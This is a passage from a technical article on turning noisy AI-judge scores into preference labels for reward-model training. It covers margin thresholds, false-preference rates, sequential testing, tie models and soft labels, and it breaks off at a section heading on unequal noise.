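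Recent pipelines nevertheless often use fixed margins. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) trains a model to reconstruct a text from a language model's internal activations. The pipeline samples eight reconstructions, pairs the one with the highest reward with the one with the lowest, and keeps the pair only if their rewards differ by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward combines an AI judge's scores with an automatic check of how many names and numbers match. Judge scores run from 0 to 4 and are divided by 4, so one point is worth 0.25. A one-point lead therefore passes the margin if the reward is a single judge score, but if the reward is the average of two judge scores, the combined lead has to be two points. The strictness of the margin thus depends on how the reward is calculated, and the margin is not based on the noise in the reward. The pipeline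 also requires the preferred text to match names and numbers at least as well as the rejected one, which can rule out a pair that passes the margin.

*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) uses two fixed margins to build preference pairs for a model that transcribes scanned documents. A judge scored five transcriptions of each document from 0 to 1,000 on four criteria, and the pipeline averaged the four scores and compared all ten possible pairs. It discarded a pair if both transcriptions scored below 800. Otherwise, the gap had to be at least 400 points if the better transcription scored between 800 and 900, and at least 200 points if it scored 900 or more. After these and other quality checks, 49,170 of 237,260 candidate pairs (about 21%) remained. Cardoso and colleagues chose the wider margin for mediocre transcriptions mainly because small gaps can produce conflicting training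 updates, though it would also make sense if the judge's scores were noisier for those transcriptions.

Both pipelines use the pairs to train a language model directly, through direct preference optimisation, rather than to train a reward model, but the labelling problem is the same.

A wide margin can worsen results even when there is no noise. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) simulated annotators who compared segments of robot behaviour by their known rewards and called two segments equal if the rewards differed by less than 12.5. The robots succeeded more often with smaller thresholds. With a threshold of 25, the paper's method did only about as well on one task as a simpler baseline that it had otherwise beaten. The method sorts segments into ranked lists, so ties probably hurt it more than they would hurt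 training on separate pairs.

A fixed margin still makes sense as a minimum. If a lead of less than 0.3 points has no practical importance, or could easily come from a small bias in the judge, the developer can require the lead to exceed both 0.3 and ks. The minimum also prevents a pair with an estimated standard error of zero from getting a label because of a trivial lead.

### What each value of k costs

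In the running example, true gaps and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so measured gaps have a standard deviation of √2 and the kept fraction is 2Φ(−k/√2). The share of false preferences among the labels is exactly a quarter of the kept fraction. This relation holds only when true gaps and errors have equal spread.

| k | Kept fraction | False preferences among the labels | Chance that a pair exactly at the margin is false |
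|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 18% | 36% |
| 1 | 48% | 12% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 7% | 14% |
| 2 | 16% | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.8% | 2% |

Each further increase in k removes more correct labels for every false one it removes. Out of 1,000 pairs, raising k from 0 to 1 removes about 193 false labels and 328 correct ones, or 1.7 correct labels for each false one. Raising k from 1 to 2 removes another 51 false labels and 271 correct ones, or 5.3 correct labels for each false one.

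Averaging several scores per response is the other way to reduce false preferences. If the standard error of 1 comes from a single score per response, averaging four scores lowers the share of false preferences to the 15% calculated earlier, with every pair still labelled. Setting k = 1 gives an only slightly lower share, 12%, and leaves half the pairs unlabelled.

That comparison ignores the cost of the extra judge calls. Here is what 8,000 calls can buy:

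| Pairs measured | Scores per response | k | Labels | False preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 14.8% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 655 | 4.9% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,918 | 12.0% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1.63 | 1,000 | 6.2% |

If extra pairs take almost no resources to obtain, measuring more of them once each and filtering is clearly better here. It produces less than half as many false preferences as averaging without a margin, for the same number of labels. But the developer has to know the standard error from a pilot, because noise can't be estimated from single scores. Generating the extra responses also takes some resources, and the labels that remain after filtering come mostly from pairs with large gaps. A developer who has a fixed set of pairs, or who particularly needs labels on close pairs, is better off averaging first and filtering lightly afterwards.

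### Why k = 1.96 does not promise 5% false preferences

With the usual threshold of 1.96, a pair with no true gap has a 5% chance of passing. But the developer wants to know how many of the pairs that pass have the wrong label, and this depends on how large the true gaps usually are.

To calculate it, suppose again that true gaps and errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations τ and s. Let

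ρ = τ²/(τ² + s²),

which is the share of the variance in measured gaps that comes from true gaps. Bayes' rule then says that, for a pair with measured gap M, the true gap is normally distributed with mean ρM and variance ρs². The true gap tends to be smaller than the measured one, because a large measured gap usually owes something to luck. The label is false if the true gap has the opposite sign to M. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

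P(label is false, given M) = Φ(−√ρ · |M|/s),

and one minus this is the probability that the sign is right.

With τ = 1 and s = 1, √ρ is 0.71, and the label on a pair at k = 1.96 has about an 8% chance of being false. With τ = 0.25 and s = 1, √ρ is only 0.24, so the chance is Φ(−0.475), or 32%. Most labeled pairs are further above the margin, which lowers the average, but 28% of the labels are still false and only 6% of the pairs get one. Without any margin, 42% of the labels would be false.

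Filtering also loses its advantage over averaging in this case, because when noise is much larger than the true gaps, a large measured gap is mostly evidence of a large error. With 16 scores per response, the standard error falls to 0.25, the same as the spread of the true gaps, and labelling every pair gives 25% false preferences. Scoring 16 times as many pairs once each and filtering at k = 1.96 would take the same number of calls but produce slightly fewer labels and more errors.

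The same formula shows a limitation of the scaled margin. A single k gives every tie the same chance of passing, but it does not give every label the same chance of being right. With τ = 1 and k = 2, a pair exactly at the margin has a 4% chance of being false if s = 0.5 and a 19% chance if s = 2. To keep the chance below a level q, the developer needs

|M|/s > z/√ρ,

where z is the number of standard errors that a normal variable exceeds with probability q, such as 1.645 for 5%. At s = 1, this requires 2.3 standard errors when τ = 1 and 6.8 when τ = 0.25. Practically no pair would reach 6.8, so the developer would have to reduce the noise first.

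Developers often care more about the share of false labels in the whole dataset than about the riskiest pair they accept. They can then calculate each pair's chance of a false label, sort the pairs from lowest chance to highest, and accept them in that order until the average chance among the accepted pairs reaches the tolerated level. In the running example, a tolerance of 5% means accepting a fifth of the pairs and corresponds to k = 1.81.

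A rougher guarantee requires no assumption about the true gaps. Each measured pair has at most a Φ(−k) chance of receiving a false label, or 2.5% at k = 1.96. Only some pairs receive labels, so the share of labels that are false can be as high as Φ(−k) divided by the fraction of pairs kept. In a large dataset, that limit is about 5% if half the pairs are kept and over 40% if 6% are kept. So when few pairs are kept at k = 1.96, many of the labels may be false, even though each passed a significance test.

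### Estimating the spread of true gaps

The developer never observes true gaps but can still estimate their spread. If errors are independent of true gaps, the two variances add up, so

τ² ≈ (average of M²) − (average of s²),

where both averages run over all measured pairs. The formula uses the average of M² instead of the variance because which response comes first is arbitrary.

For example, if M² averages 1.50 and s² averages 0.90, then τ² is about 0.60 and τ is about 0.77. If the gaps are roughly normal, the average of M² over n pairs has a relative standard error of √(2/n). With 2,000 pairs, the estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 0.30, and the estimate is too imprecise to use for choosing k. A negative estimate means there is no sign in the data of real differences beyond the noise.

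A variant avoids standard errors. The developer splits each response's scores into two independent halves and computes the measured gap from each half. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so the average product of the two gaps estimates τ².

Both methods count systematic error, such as a judge's bias toward long answers, as part of the true gap. This makes the estimated τ too high, and the calculated chance of a false label becomes the chance that the label disagrees with the judge's own average over unlimited repeated scorings. The developer should also estimate τ from pairs formed at random, before any filtering, and separately for tasks that differ a lot. A normal distribution may fit badly, for instance when the problems are easy and most responses are equally good but a few are much worse.

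With trusted labels, a developer can set the threshold without assuming a normal distribution. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes how to do this for a judge that picks the better of two responses and gives a confidence for each choice. People first label a random sample of pairs. For each possible confidence threshold, the developer takes the sample pairs that reach it, counts how often the judge disagrees with the people, and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate. The developer then uses a threshold at which this bound is below the tolerated error. The judge's confidence comes from prompting the model several times, each time with a few labelled examples from a different annotator, and combining the predictions. The developer could use |M|/s instead of this confidence.

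With a small sample, the upper bound on the error rate can be well above the observed rate. If 10 out of 200 accepted pairs are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is about 8%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the developer needs at least 59 accepted pairs, even if none of them are wrong.

*SCOPE* (2026) also sets a threshold to meet a target error rate, and improves the confidence measure. It presents each pair to the judge in both orders and combines the two preference probabilities. Uncertainty is highest when the combined probability is close to one half. A judge that favours whichever response comes first would look confident in either order alone, but combining the orders moves the probability towards one half. This method requires two judge calls per pair.

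### Pairing the best response with the worst

So far, the developer has chosen each pair before seeing the scores. Many pipelines, including the one Zhao and colleagues use, instead score several responses and pair the highest with the lowest. The usual significance test is then invalid, because the developer has picked the two most extreme scores.

If eight responses are equally good and their mean scores are independent and equally noisy, the highest and lowest scores will still differ on average by about 2.0 times the standard error of the difference between two scores. That pair therefore passes the 1.96 test about half the time. The studentized range distribution, which describes the spread between the largest and smallest of several means, gives the threshold that lowers this chance to 5%.

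| Responses scored | Chance of passing k = 1.96 if all are equally good | k needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.57 |
| 8 | 51% | 3.03 |
| 16 | 85% | 3.43 |

These values apply when the standard error is known. If the developer estimates it by pooling four scores from each of eight responses, the threshold rises from 3.03 to 3.31.

Best-against-worst pairing can still be a good choice despite needing a strict test for ties, because it also finds larger true gaps when responses really differ. In the running example, where true rewards and errors have equal spread, choosing the highest and lowest of eight single scores gives only about 4% false preferences without a margin. That takes eight scores per label, while random pairs filtered at k = 2 take almost 13 for the same accuracy. But if true gaps have a quarter of the spread of the noise, about 31% of the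 best-against-worst labels are false.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study how many responses to draw before pairing in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They recommend larger sets when preference labels are scarce and smaller ones when generating responses is the bottleneck. Larger sets produce wider reward gaps but leave fewer comparisons between middling responses. Their theory assumes that responses are selected by their true reward, so none of the preferences are false. With measured rewards, drawing more responses also makes it more likely that a response is selected because of a large measurement error.

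One way to allow for this is to use the stricter thresholds in the table. Another is to use the probability formula above. It remains correct for the selected pair if true rewards and errors are normal and independent across responses, because Bayes' rule already discounts the measured gap for luck. However, the formula needs an accurate estimate of τ, which must come from unselected pairs. Best-against-worst pairs have unusually large measured gaps, so they would make the true gaps look far more spread out than they are.

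The remedy with the fewest assumptions is to score the selected pair again. The developer uses the first scores only to choose the two responses, then discards them and applies the ordinary margin to the new scores. The new scores don't contain the errors that affected the selection, so the usual 1.96 threshold is valid again. In the running example, scoring eight responses once and then the chosen two four more times takes 16 calls. The new gap has a standard error of 0.5 and must reach 0.98. Scoring all eight twice also takes 16 calls, but the gap must then reach 2.14 under the studentized range. The new gap is smaller on average, 1.4 compared with 2.5, but it exceeds its margin by more.

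Rescoring with the same judge does not remove systematic error. If the judge overrates confident writing, the most confidently written of eight responses will often get the highest score, and its new score will be too high as well. Using a different judge or a reworded prompt in the second round would catch some of these errors.

When a developer labels many pairs from the same responses, as Cardoso and colleagues do with all ten pairs from five transcriptions, one unlucky score can produce several false labels. Training data can tolerate some errors, so controlling the expected share of false preferences is more useful than limiting the chance of even one false label in the whole dataset. For 10,000 pairs, keeping that chance to 5% by splitting the risk evenly would require k = 4.4, which is too strict.

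### Scoring until the sign is clear

A developer can save calls by scoring both responses repeatedly and stopping as soon as one is clearly ahead. Easy pairs then need fewer calls, which leaves more for harder ones. But checking the ordinary margin after every round is risky, because each check is another chance for noise to push the gap past the margin. Once that happens, the developer stops and collects no further scores that might shrink the gap.

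Suppose a pair has no true gap, the errors are normal and the developer knows their standard deviation. If the developer checks at k = 1.96 after each round, the chance that the pair passes at some point is 5% with one check, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. With no limit on the number of rounds, the pair is certain to pass eventually.

If the developer plans a fixed number of equally spaced checks, the simplest solution is to use the same higher threshold at every check. Setting k = 2.41 for five checks, or k = 2.56 for ten, restores the overall 5% error rate. Another version starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it at each check, from 4.56 to 2.04 over five checks. The final test is then hardly stricter than an ordinary one, but few pairs stop at the first check.

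For an open-ended number of checks, the developer needs a test that stays valid whenever scoring stops. With normal errors and a known standard deviation, one classical test uses the threshold

k = √((1 + 1/n) · ln((n + 1)/α²))

after n scores per response. The chance that a pair with no true gap ever crosses it is at most α. For α = 0.05, the threshold stays between 3.0 and 3.3 standard errors from the second score to the hundredth. The developer needs a pooled standard deviation from earlier data to use it.

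Success rates from rollouts are not normally distributed, but they are bounded, so Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normal assumption. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis used it to derive a margin that holds for a single check after a number of rollouts fixed in advance. To check after every rollout, the developer can replace the error probability δ with δ/(c(c + 1)) at check number c. These probabilities sum to at most δ, however long the sampling continues. With δ = 0.05 and 50 rollouts per response, this raises the margin on the difference in success rates from 0.35 to 0.66, which is practical only when one response succeeds far more often than the other.

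Sharper tests exist for bounded measurements. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses one to rank robot policies, the programs that control a robot, from a small number of trials. The test updates a p-value for each pair of policies after every trial. If there is no difference in the tested direction, the probability that the p-value ever falls below α is at most α. An evaluator can therefore look at the results at any time, continue or stop, and choose which policy to try next based on the results so far.

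*AnyRank* also limits the chance that the ranking contains any wrong comparison. It divides the total error allowance among the comparisons and, when one is settled, reassigns its share to those still open. The evaluator can use earlier knowledge, such as simulator results, to choose the initial division, but must fix it before collecting data. Poor guesses then lead to extra trials but don't invalidate the ranking. Badithela and colleagues report up to 50% fewer robot trials than existing rigorous methods. That figure comes from ranking a few policies in detail, so it may not apply to thousands of unrelated response pairs. One of their shortcuts does apply to prompts with several responses. If the tests show that A beats B and B beats C, the evaluator can conclude that A beats C without further measurement.

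A Bayesian developer can also stop when the calculated chance of a false label falls below, say, 5%. If the assumed distribution of true gaps is correct, this probability remains valid however often the developer checks it. If the assumption is wrong, the procedure does not correct the error. For example, with s = 1, a developer who assumes τ = 1 would accept a gap of 2.33 standard errors as 95% safe, but if τ is really 0.25, the chance of a false label is about 29%. The sequential tests offer a weaker guarantee because they control errors among ties, not among accepted labels, but that guarantee does not depend on τ.

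Every sequential rule also needs a way to stop without picking a winner, because two nearly equal responses could otherwise require hundreds of calls. One of the variants that Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis tested removes states where no action seems likely to win and replaces them with new ones. They warned that it might keep rejecting states with small differences until it found one with a large difference, which would leave parts of the problem without training examples. It is simpler to cap the number of scores per response and treat a pair as insignificant if it reaches the cap without crossing its threshold.

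## What to do with pairs that fail the test

A scaled margin can leave a large share of pairs unlabeled. In the running example, 52% of pairs are insignificant at k = 1. Their measured gaps still carry some information, because the response with the higher measured reward is truly better in 63% of them.

The developer can drop these pairs, label them as ties, give them soft labels, or train the reward model to reproduce the measured gap. In the table, d is the predicted gap (the reward model's score for A minus its score for B), M is the measured gap, s is its standard error, and q is the estimated probability that A is better.

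| Choice | Training target | Loss for the pair | Loss is lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | none | 0 | any d |
| Tie | 1/2 | −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) | d = 0 |
| Soft label | q | −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d) | d = log(q/(1 − q)) |
| Regression | M | (d − M)²/(2s²) | d = M |

Dropping these pairs is the simplest choice and needs no assumptions beyond those of the test. Lagoudakis and Parr (2003) likewise dropped states in which all actions seemed equally good. However, dropping pairs discards whatever the reward model could have learned from close ones.

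### "Not distinguished" does not mean "equally good"

A tie label means that two responses are equally good, but a failed test means only that the measurement did not establish which is better. In the running example, the true gaps of the pairs that fail the test at k = 1 have a standard deviation of 0.76, compared with 1 for all pairs, and 19% of these gaps are larger than 1.

Showing that two responses are about equally good requires a different test. The developer can choose the largest gap that makes no practical difference, say 0.3 points, and call a pair a tie only if the whole range M ± 1.645s lies within 0.3 of zero, where M is the estimated gap and s is its standard error. A pair whose true gap is 0.3 or more then has at most a 5% chance of being called a tie. If M is 0.1, a pair with an s of 0.1 qualifies because the range is −0.06 to 0.26, but a pair with an s of 0.9 does not because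 the range is −1.38 to 1.58. No pair can qualify unless s is below 0.18.

Suppose the developer skips this check and gives every insignificant pair a target of one half. Consider many similar pairs with a true gap of 1 and a standard error of 1. With no margin, 84% of hard labels name the better response, and a reward model that fits them learns a gap of 1.67. With ties, the average target is

½[Φ(D/s − k) + Φ(D/s + k)],

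where D is the true gap. The learned gap falls to 1.04 at k = 1, 0.32 at k = 2 and 0.05 at k = 3. The developer raised k to make the labels more reliable, but the reward model now scores clearly different responses as nearly equal. The effect is worst for noisy pairs. At k = 2, a true gap of 1 becomes a learned gap of 1.10 if s is 0.5, but only 0.12 if s is 2.

*SoliReward* (2025) describes this problem in reward models for generated video. If annotators mark videos one at a time as deformed or not, two deformed videos get the same mark even though one may be much worse. A reward model trained with 150,000 pairs of flawed videos as ties was less accurate than one trained without them. The two models also used different loss functions, so the ties may not explain the whole difference.

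Many ties also disappear when the developer measures again. *IRPM* (2026) tested a reward model that writes out a score for each response, and found that 8.2% of pairs had exactly equal scores. Averaging eight scores per response cut this to 0.47%. The drop shows that an exact tie was weak evidence of equality, but it does not prove that the tied responses differed in quality, because averages rarely coincide even for equally good responses.

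### Tests with true ties

Some experiments use ties between options whose true rewards the experimenter knows. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for teaching simulated robots from preferences. A simulated teacher compares two clips of robot behaviour by their total true reward. Under the "equal" rule, the teacher gives a target of one half if the totals differ by less than a threshold. Under the "skip" rule, the teacher discards the pair if even the better clip's total is below a threshold, so it removes pairs of poor clips, not close pairs.

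On a task with a four-legged walking robot, both rules produced better results than a teacher that always named the better clip. This result is early, but researchers, including Kim and Choi (2026) in *To Go Far, Go Together*, still use the benchmark's noise settings. The equal rule applies a fixed margin to error-free rewards, so its success supports labeling nearly equal pairs as ties, but not pairs that are merely hard to measure.

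More recently, *RENEW* (2026) compared dropping ties with giving them a target of one half. It trained world models, which predict how an environment will change, on 10,000 preference labels in three puzzle environments. Over five runs each, the mean prediction error was 0.022 with or without ties in a maze. Including ties lowered it from 1.32 to 1.27 in a sliding puzzle and raised it from 0.078 to 0.085 in the box-pushing game Sokoban, but the confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. The two candidates in each tie had exactly the same error, so the tie labels were correct, yet including them made little difference.

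### The Rao–Kupper model

The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes. The Rao–Kupper model, published in 1967, adds a tie as a third:

- P(A preferred) = σ(d − log θ)
- P(B preferred) = σ(−d − log θ)
- P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

The parameter θ is at least 1, and log θ is the tie threshold. At θ = 1, ties have probability zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The loss is the negative log probability of the observed outcome. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a video reward model this way with θ = 5, a tie threshold of about 1.61.

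| Predicted gap d | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |

A wrong tie label pulls the predicted gap towards zero more strongly under the Rao–Kupper loss than under a target of one half. At a predicted gap of 3, the gradient is 0.79 with Rao–Kupper and 0.45 with the one-half target. Rao–Kupper is therefore riskier if many of the "ties" are just noisy measurements.

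The main alternative is Davidson's model from 1970, which makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths, where a response's strength is exp(r). *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes both models as ways to rank language models. When there is a winner, Davidson's model gives A the same probability of winning as Bradley–Terry does. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that this is not true of the Rao–Kupper model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) reports that the two models treat wins and ties similarly in practice.

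*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied a tie model to reward learning and called for human-labelled datasets that include ties. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the Rao–Kupper loss keeps the predicted reward gaps between tied videos near zero while preserving large gaps for clear wins. A near-zero gap is right if the tied videos are equally good, but not if the annotators could not decide.

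Rao–Kupper also fits a scaled margin poorly, because its threshold is the same for every pair while ks varies. A better match is the threshold that Glenn and David added to Thurstone's normal-error model in 1960, with each pair's own standard error:

- P(label A) = Φ(d/s − k)
- P(label B) = Φ(−d/s − k)
- P(insignificant) = 1 − P(label A) − P(label B)

Here d must be in the same units as the measured rewards. If d is 1 and k is 1, the test fails 16% of the time when s is 0.5 and 62% of the time when s is 2. A failed test is therefore unsurprising for a noisy pair and changes the reward model little. This loss uses pairs that fail the test without treating them as ties.

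### Ordinal feedback

An ordinal label has more than two levels, such as "better", "same" and "worse". In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of one and two billion parameters on simulated labels of this kind. They used a larger reward model to estimate the probability z that the first response in each pair was better, then generated labels at different levels of detail and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The results are averages over five runs.

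| Training labels | Llama, 1 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels (0, 1) | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The probability z itself | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were less than one percentage point. Part of the gain also came from how the experiment generated labels. When z was 0.8, two-level labels were wrong 20% of the time. Three-level labels were right 60% of the time and ties the other 40%, so they never marked the wrong response as better. A scaled margin cannot eliminate false preferences. In the running example, 12% of the labels that pass at k = 1 are false.

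A second experiment fixed the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. With 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% ties, the Gemma model scored 83.2%, 84.9%, 82.8% and 82.4% on RewardBench, and the Llama model scored 76.6%, 76.7%, 75.5% and 77.5%, so ties had no consistent effect on that benchmark. Including some ties did raise accuracy on held-out pairs similar to the training data, by up to 1.7 points for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama. Training on ties alone failed because a reward model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

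The theory behind the method requires the average label for a pair to equal the population's probability of preferring the first response. The equivalent rule for measurements is that the average label equals the probability that a single measurement favours the first response. Ties from a scaled margin break this rule. If the true gap equals one standard error, a single measurement favours the better response 84% of the time, but labelling measured gaps within one standard error as ties (k = 1) lowers the average label to 0.74. Liu and colleagues also argue against the Rao–Kupper model because it adds a parameter to tune, handles only three levels, and predicts ties, which a reward model doesn't need to do.

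### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the direction of the measured gap without overstating the evidence. The developer can use the posterior probability that A is better, Φ(√ρ · M/s), as the target q. In the running example, √ρ is 0.71 and s is 1, so measured gaps of 0.3, 1 and 2 give targets of 0.58, 0.76 and 0.92. The loss for these pairs is lowest at predicted gaps of 0.34, 1.15 and 2.46.

With soft labels, the developer no longer needs a margin. If only the pairs that fail the test get soft labels, the target jumps arbitrarily at the margin. At k = 1, a pair just below the margin gets a target of 0.76 and a pair just above it gets 1.

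Another common soft label is σ(γM), the logistic function of the raw gap M multiplied by a constant γ. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) computed these labels from GPT-4's quality scores and tuned γ on validation data. It mainly trained language models directly on the labels, then tested how well each model's implied rewards ranked response pairs. On RewardBench, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 75.6% with soft labels and 73.0% with hard labels, while a two-billion-parameter model scored 62.3% and 59.4%. These early results favour soft labels, but the experiments didn't test whether the labels should account for measurement noise.

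The raw-gap formula gives the same target however well the developer measured the gap. The posterior probability has the opposite weakness: a tiny but precisely measured gap gets a target near 1, so its size is lost. A compromise is to average σ(γD) over the posterior distribution of the true gap D, which is approximately

σ(γρM / √(1 + πγ²ρs²/8)).

For a measured gap of 1, with γ = 1 and a true-gap standard deviation of 1, the three targets are:

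| Standard error s | Logistic of the raw gap | Probability that A is better | Logistic averaged over the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The averaged version suits a developer who wants reward gaps to reflect how much better one response is than the other. Unlike the posterior probability, it requires a sensible value of γ.

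**Votes from repeated queries.** A developer can also ask a judge to compare the same two responses several times and use the share of votes for A as the soft label. That share estimates how often a single judgment would favour A, not how certain the developer should be about which response the judge favours overall. If A wins 69 of 100 independent votes, the judge almost certainly favours A overall, but the soft label is still 0.69. When there are few votes, the share can easily be too extreme, as when ten out of ten gives a hard label of 1. Adding one imaginary vote for each side, as with rollout success rates, lowers that label to 0.92.

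In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) queried a judge ten times per pair and used the vote shares as soft labels, in a task about allocating health workers' calls to mothers. They also shifted each vote share against the model's current prediction to protect against label errors. Their policies earned 5,531 to 5,797 points of true reward, depending on the size of the shift, compared with 5,465 for standard direct preference optimisation. Results from an AI judge were mixed, with win rates of 13.5% to 17.7%, compared with 15.4% for the standard method. Because of the shift, the experiment does not isolate the benefit of soft labels.

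When votes come from different people, a 60–40 split can mean that the responses are nearly equal or that tastes differ widely. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model can represent both cases only as a small reward gap. The paper's reward model instead predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Preference labels alone cannot determine the scale of either, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. The paper fixes the scale with extra labels that show whether each response exceeds a low and a high quality threshold.

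### Regression on the measured gap

Regression uses the size of the measured gap as well as its sign. Dividing the squared error by s² gives precise measurements more weight, so a pair with a standard error of 0.5 counts 16 times as much as one with a standard error of 2. If the errors are normal and independent across pairs, with known standard errors, minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation. The target should be M rather than the smaller posterior mean ρM. The reward model already averages out noise across similar pairs, so shrinking each gap first would make the learned gaps too small.

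The developer should apply regression to all pairs, including those that pass the test. The pairs that fail are a biased sample because they exclude large measured gaps. For example, if the true gap and standard error are both 1, the measured gaps that fail at k = 1 average only 0.28.

The method assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing anywhere on the reward scale. If a judge rarely gives a 10, the step from 9 to 10 may mean much more than the step from 5 to 6, but squared error gives them equal weight. A single outlier can also dominate the loss, and a pair with an estimated standard error of zero gets infinite weight unless the developer pools the variances.

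There is little direct evidence on how well this works. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* compared regression on individual scores with Bradley–Terry training. Both became more accurate as the dataset grew, but Bradley–Terry remained more accurate. That experiment did not regress on gaps or weight them by measurement error, so it is only weak evidence against the approach.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) keeps a preference loss but adds the strength of each preference and a noise scale for each prompt. One version subtracts a margin based on the annotated strength from the predicted gap, then divides the result by the noise scale. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way, with an added correction for response length, beat standard direct preference optimisation in 68% and 65% of comparisons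 on two sets of prompts, counting ties as half a win. These win rates reflect the combined effect of all three changes. The noise scale comes from the errors of auxiliary models rather than from repeated measurements, and the authors warn that it may reflect other things, such as task difficulty.

### Choosing between them

**If more measurements are easy to get,** the developer should take them before choosing a special loss. In the running example, scoring each response four times instead of once reduces the share of insignificant pairs at k = 1 from 52% to 35%. The developer can also rescore only the pairs that failed, but must then use the stricter thresholds for repeated checks.

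**If pairs are plentiful and the standard errors are doubtful,** dropping the pairs that fail is the safest choice. Standard errors are often doubtful when each response has only two or three scores and the developer cannot pool variances across similar tasks.

**If pairs are scarce,** soft labels make better use of them, even with a rough noise model. Suppose a developer assumes that true gaps have a standard deviation of 1, but the actual value is 0.25. With a standard error of 1, a measured gap of 1 then gets a soft label of 0.76. The correct label is 0.60, so the soft label is still closer than a hard label of 1. Soft labels do not correct systematic error.

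Regression is worth testing if the reward scale is meaningful and the errors are well estimated. Success rates from many rollouts suit it well, because a difference of 0.1 always means ten more successes per hundred attempts. Scores from an AI judge suit it less well.

Tie labels are appropriate only for pairs that the developer has measured precisely enough to show that any difference is too small to matter.

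## What filtering does to the reward model

Filtering by margin selects pairs using the same noisy estimate that decides their labels. This makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also changes the size of the reward gaps the model learns and the kinds of responses it learns from.

### Larger learned gaps

Consider many similar pairs in which response A is truly better than B by D, and the measured gap has a standard error of s. As in Glenn and David's model, a pair gets the label A with probability Φ(D/s − k) and the label B with probability Φ(−D/s − k). The other pairs leave the dataset, so the share of A labels among those that remain is

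P(label A, given kept) = Φ(D/s − k) / [Φ(D/s − k) + Φ(−D/s − k)].

Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 and the standard error of the estimated gap is 1. With no margin, 69% of the labels are A. With a margin of k = 1, 31% of pairs are labeled A, 7% are labeled B and 62% get no label, so A's share of the labels rises to 82% even though the true gap hasn't changed. The margin removes more than three-quarters of the B labels but only about half of the A labels, because a B label requires an error large enough to cancel the true gap and also cross the margin.

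A Bradley–Terry model fits these labels by learning a gap of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of labels that name A.

| True gap, in standard errors | Learned gap, k = 0 | Learned gap, k = 1 | Learned gap, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.53 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.09 | 4.77 |
| 2 | 3.76 | 6.43 | 9.67 |

A margin of one standard error multiplies the learned gaps by 1.7 to 1.9, and a margin of two multiplies them by 2.6 to 3. The learned gap still grows with the true gap in every column, so if all pairs are equally noisy, the reward model ranks responses in the right order. The inflation then doesn't hurt a developer who only uses the model to pick the best of several responses.

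Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Developers usually train the language model to maximise its reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a margin makes reward differences larger, so a developer who adds one and leaves β alone pushes the language model harder towards whatever the reward model favours, including responses it favours by mistake.

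The simplest fix is to multiply all the scores by one constant, chosen to maximize the likelihood of the labels on some unfiltered held-out pairs. Alternatively, the developer can use the formula above in the training loss, with the predicted gap in place of D. The loss is then lowest at the true gap for any margin, but only if the standard errors are right.

### Unequal noise

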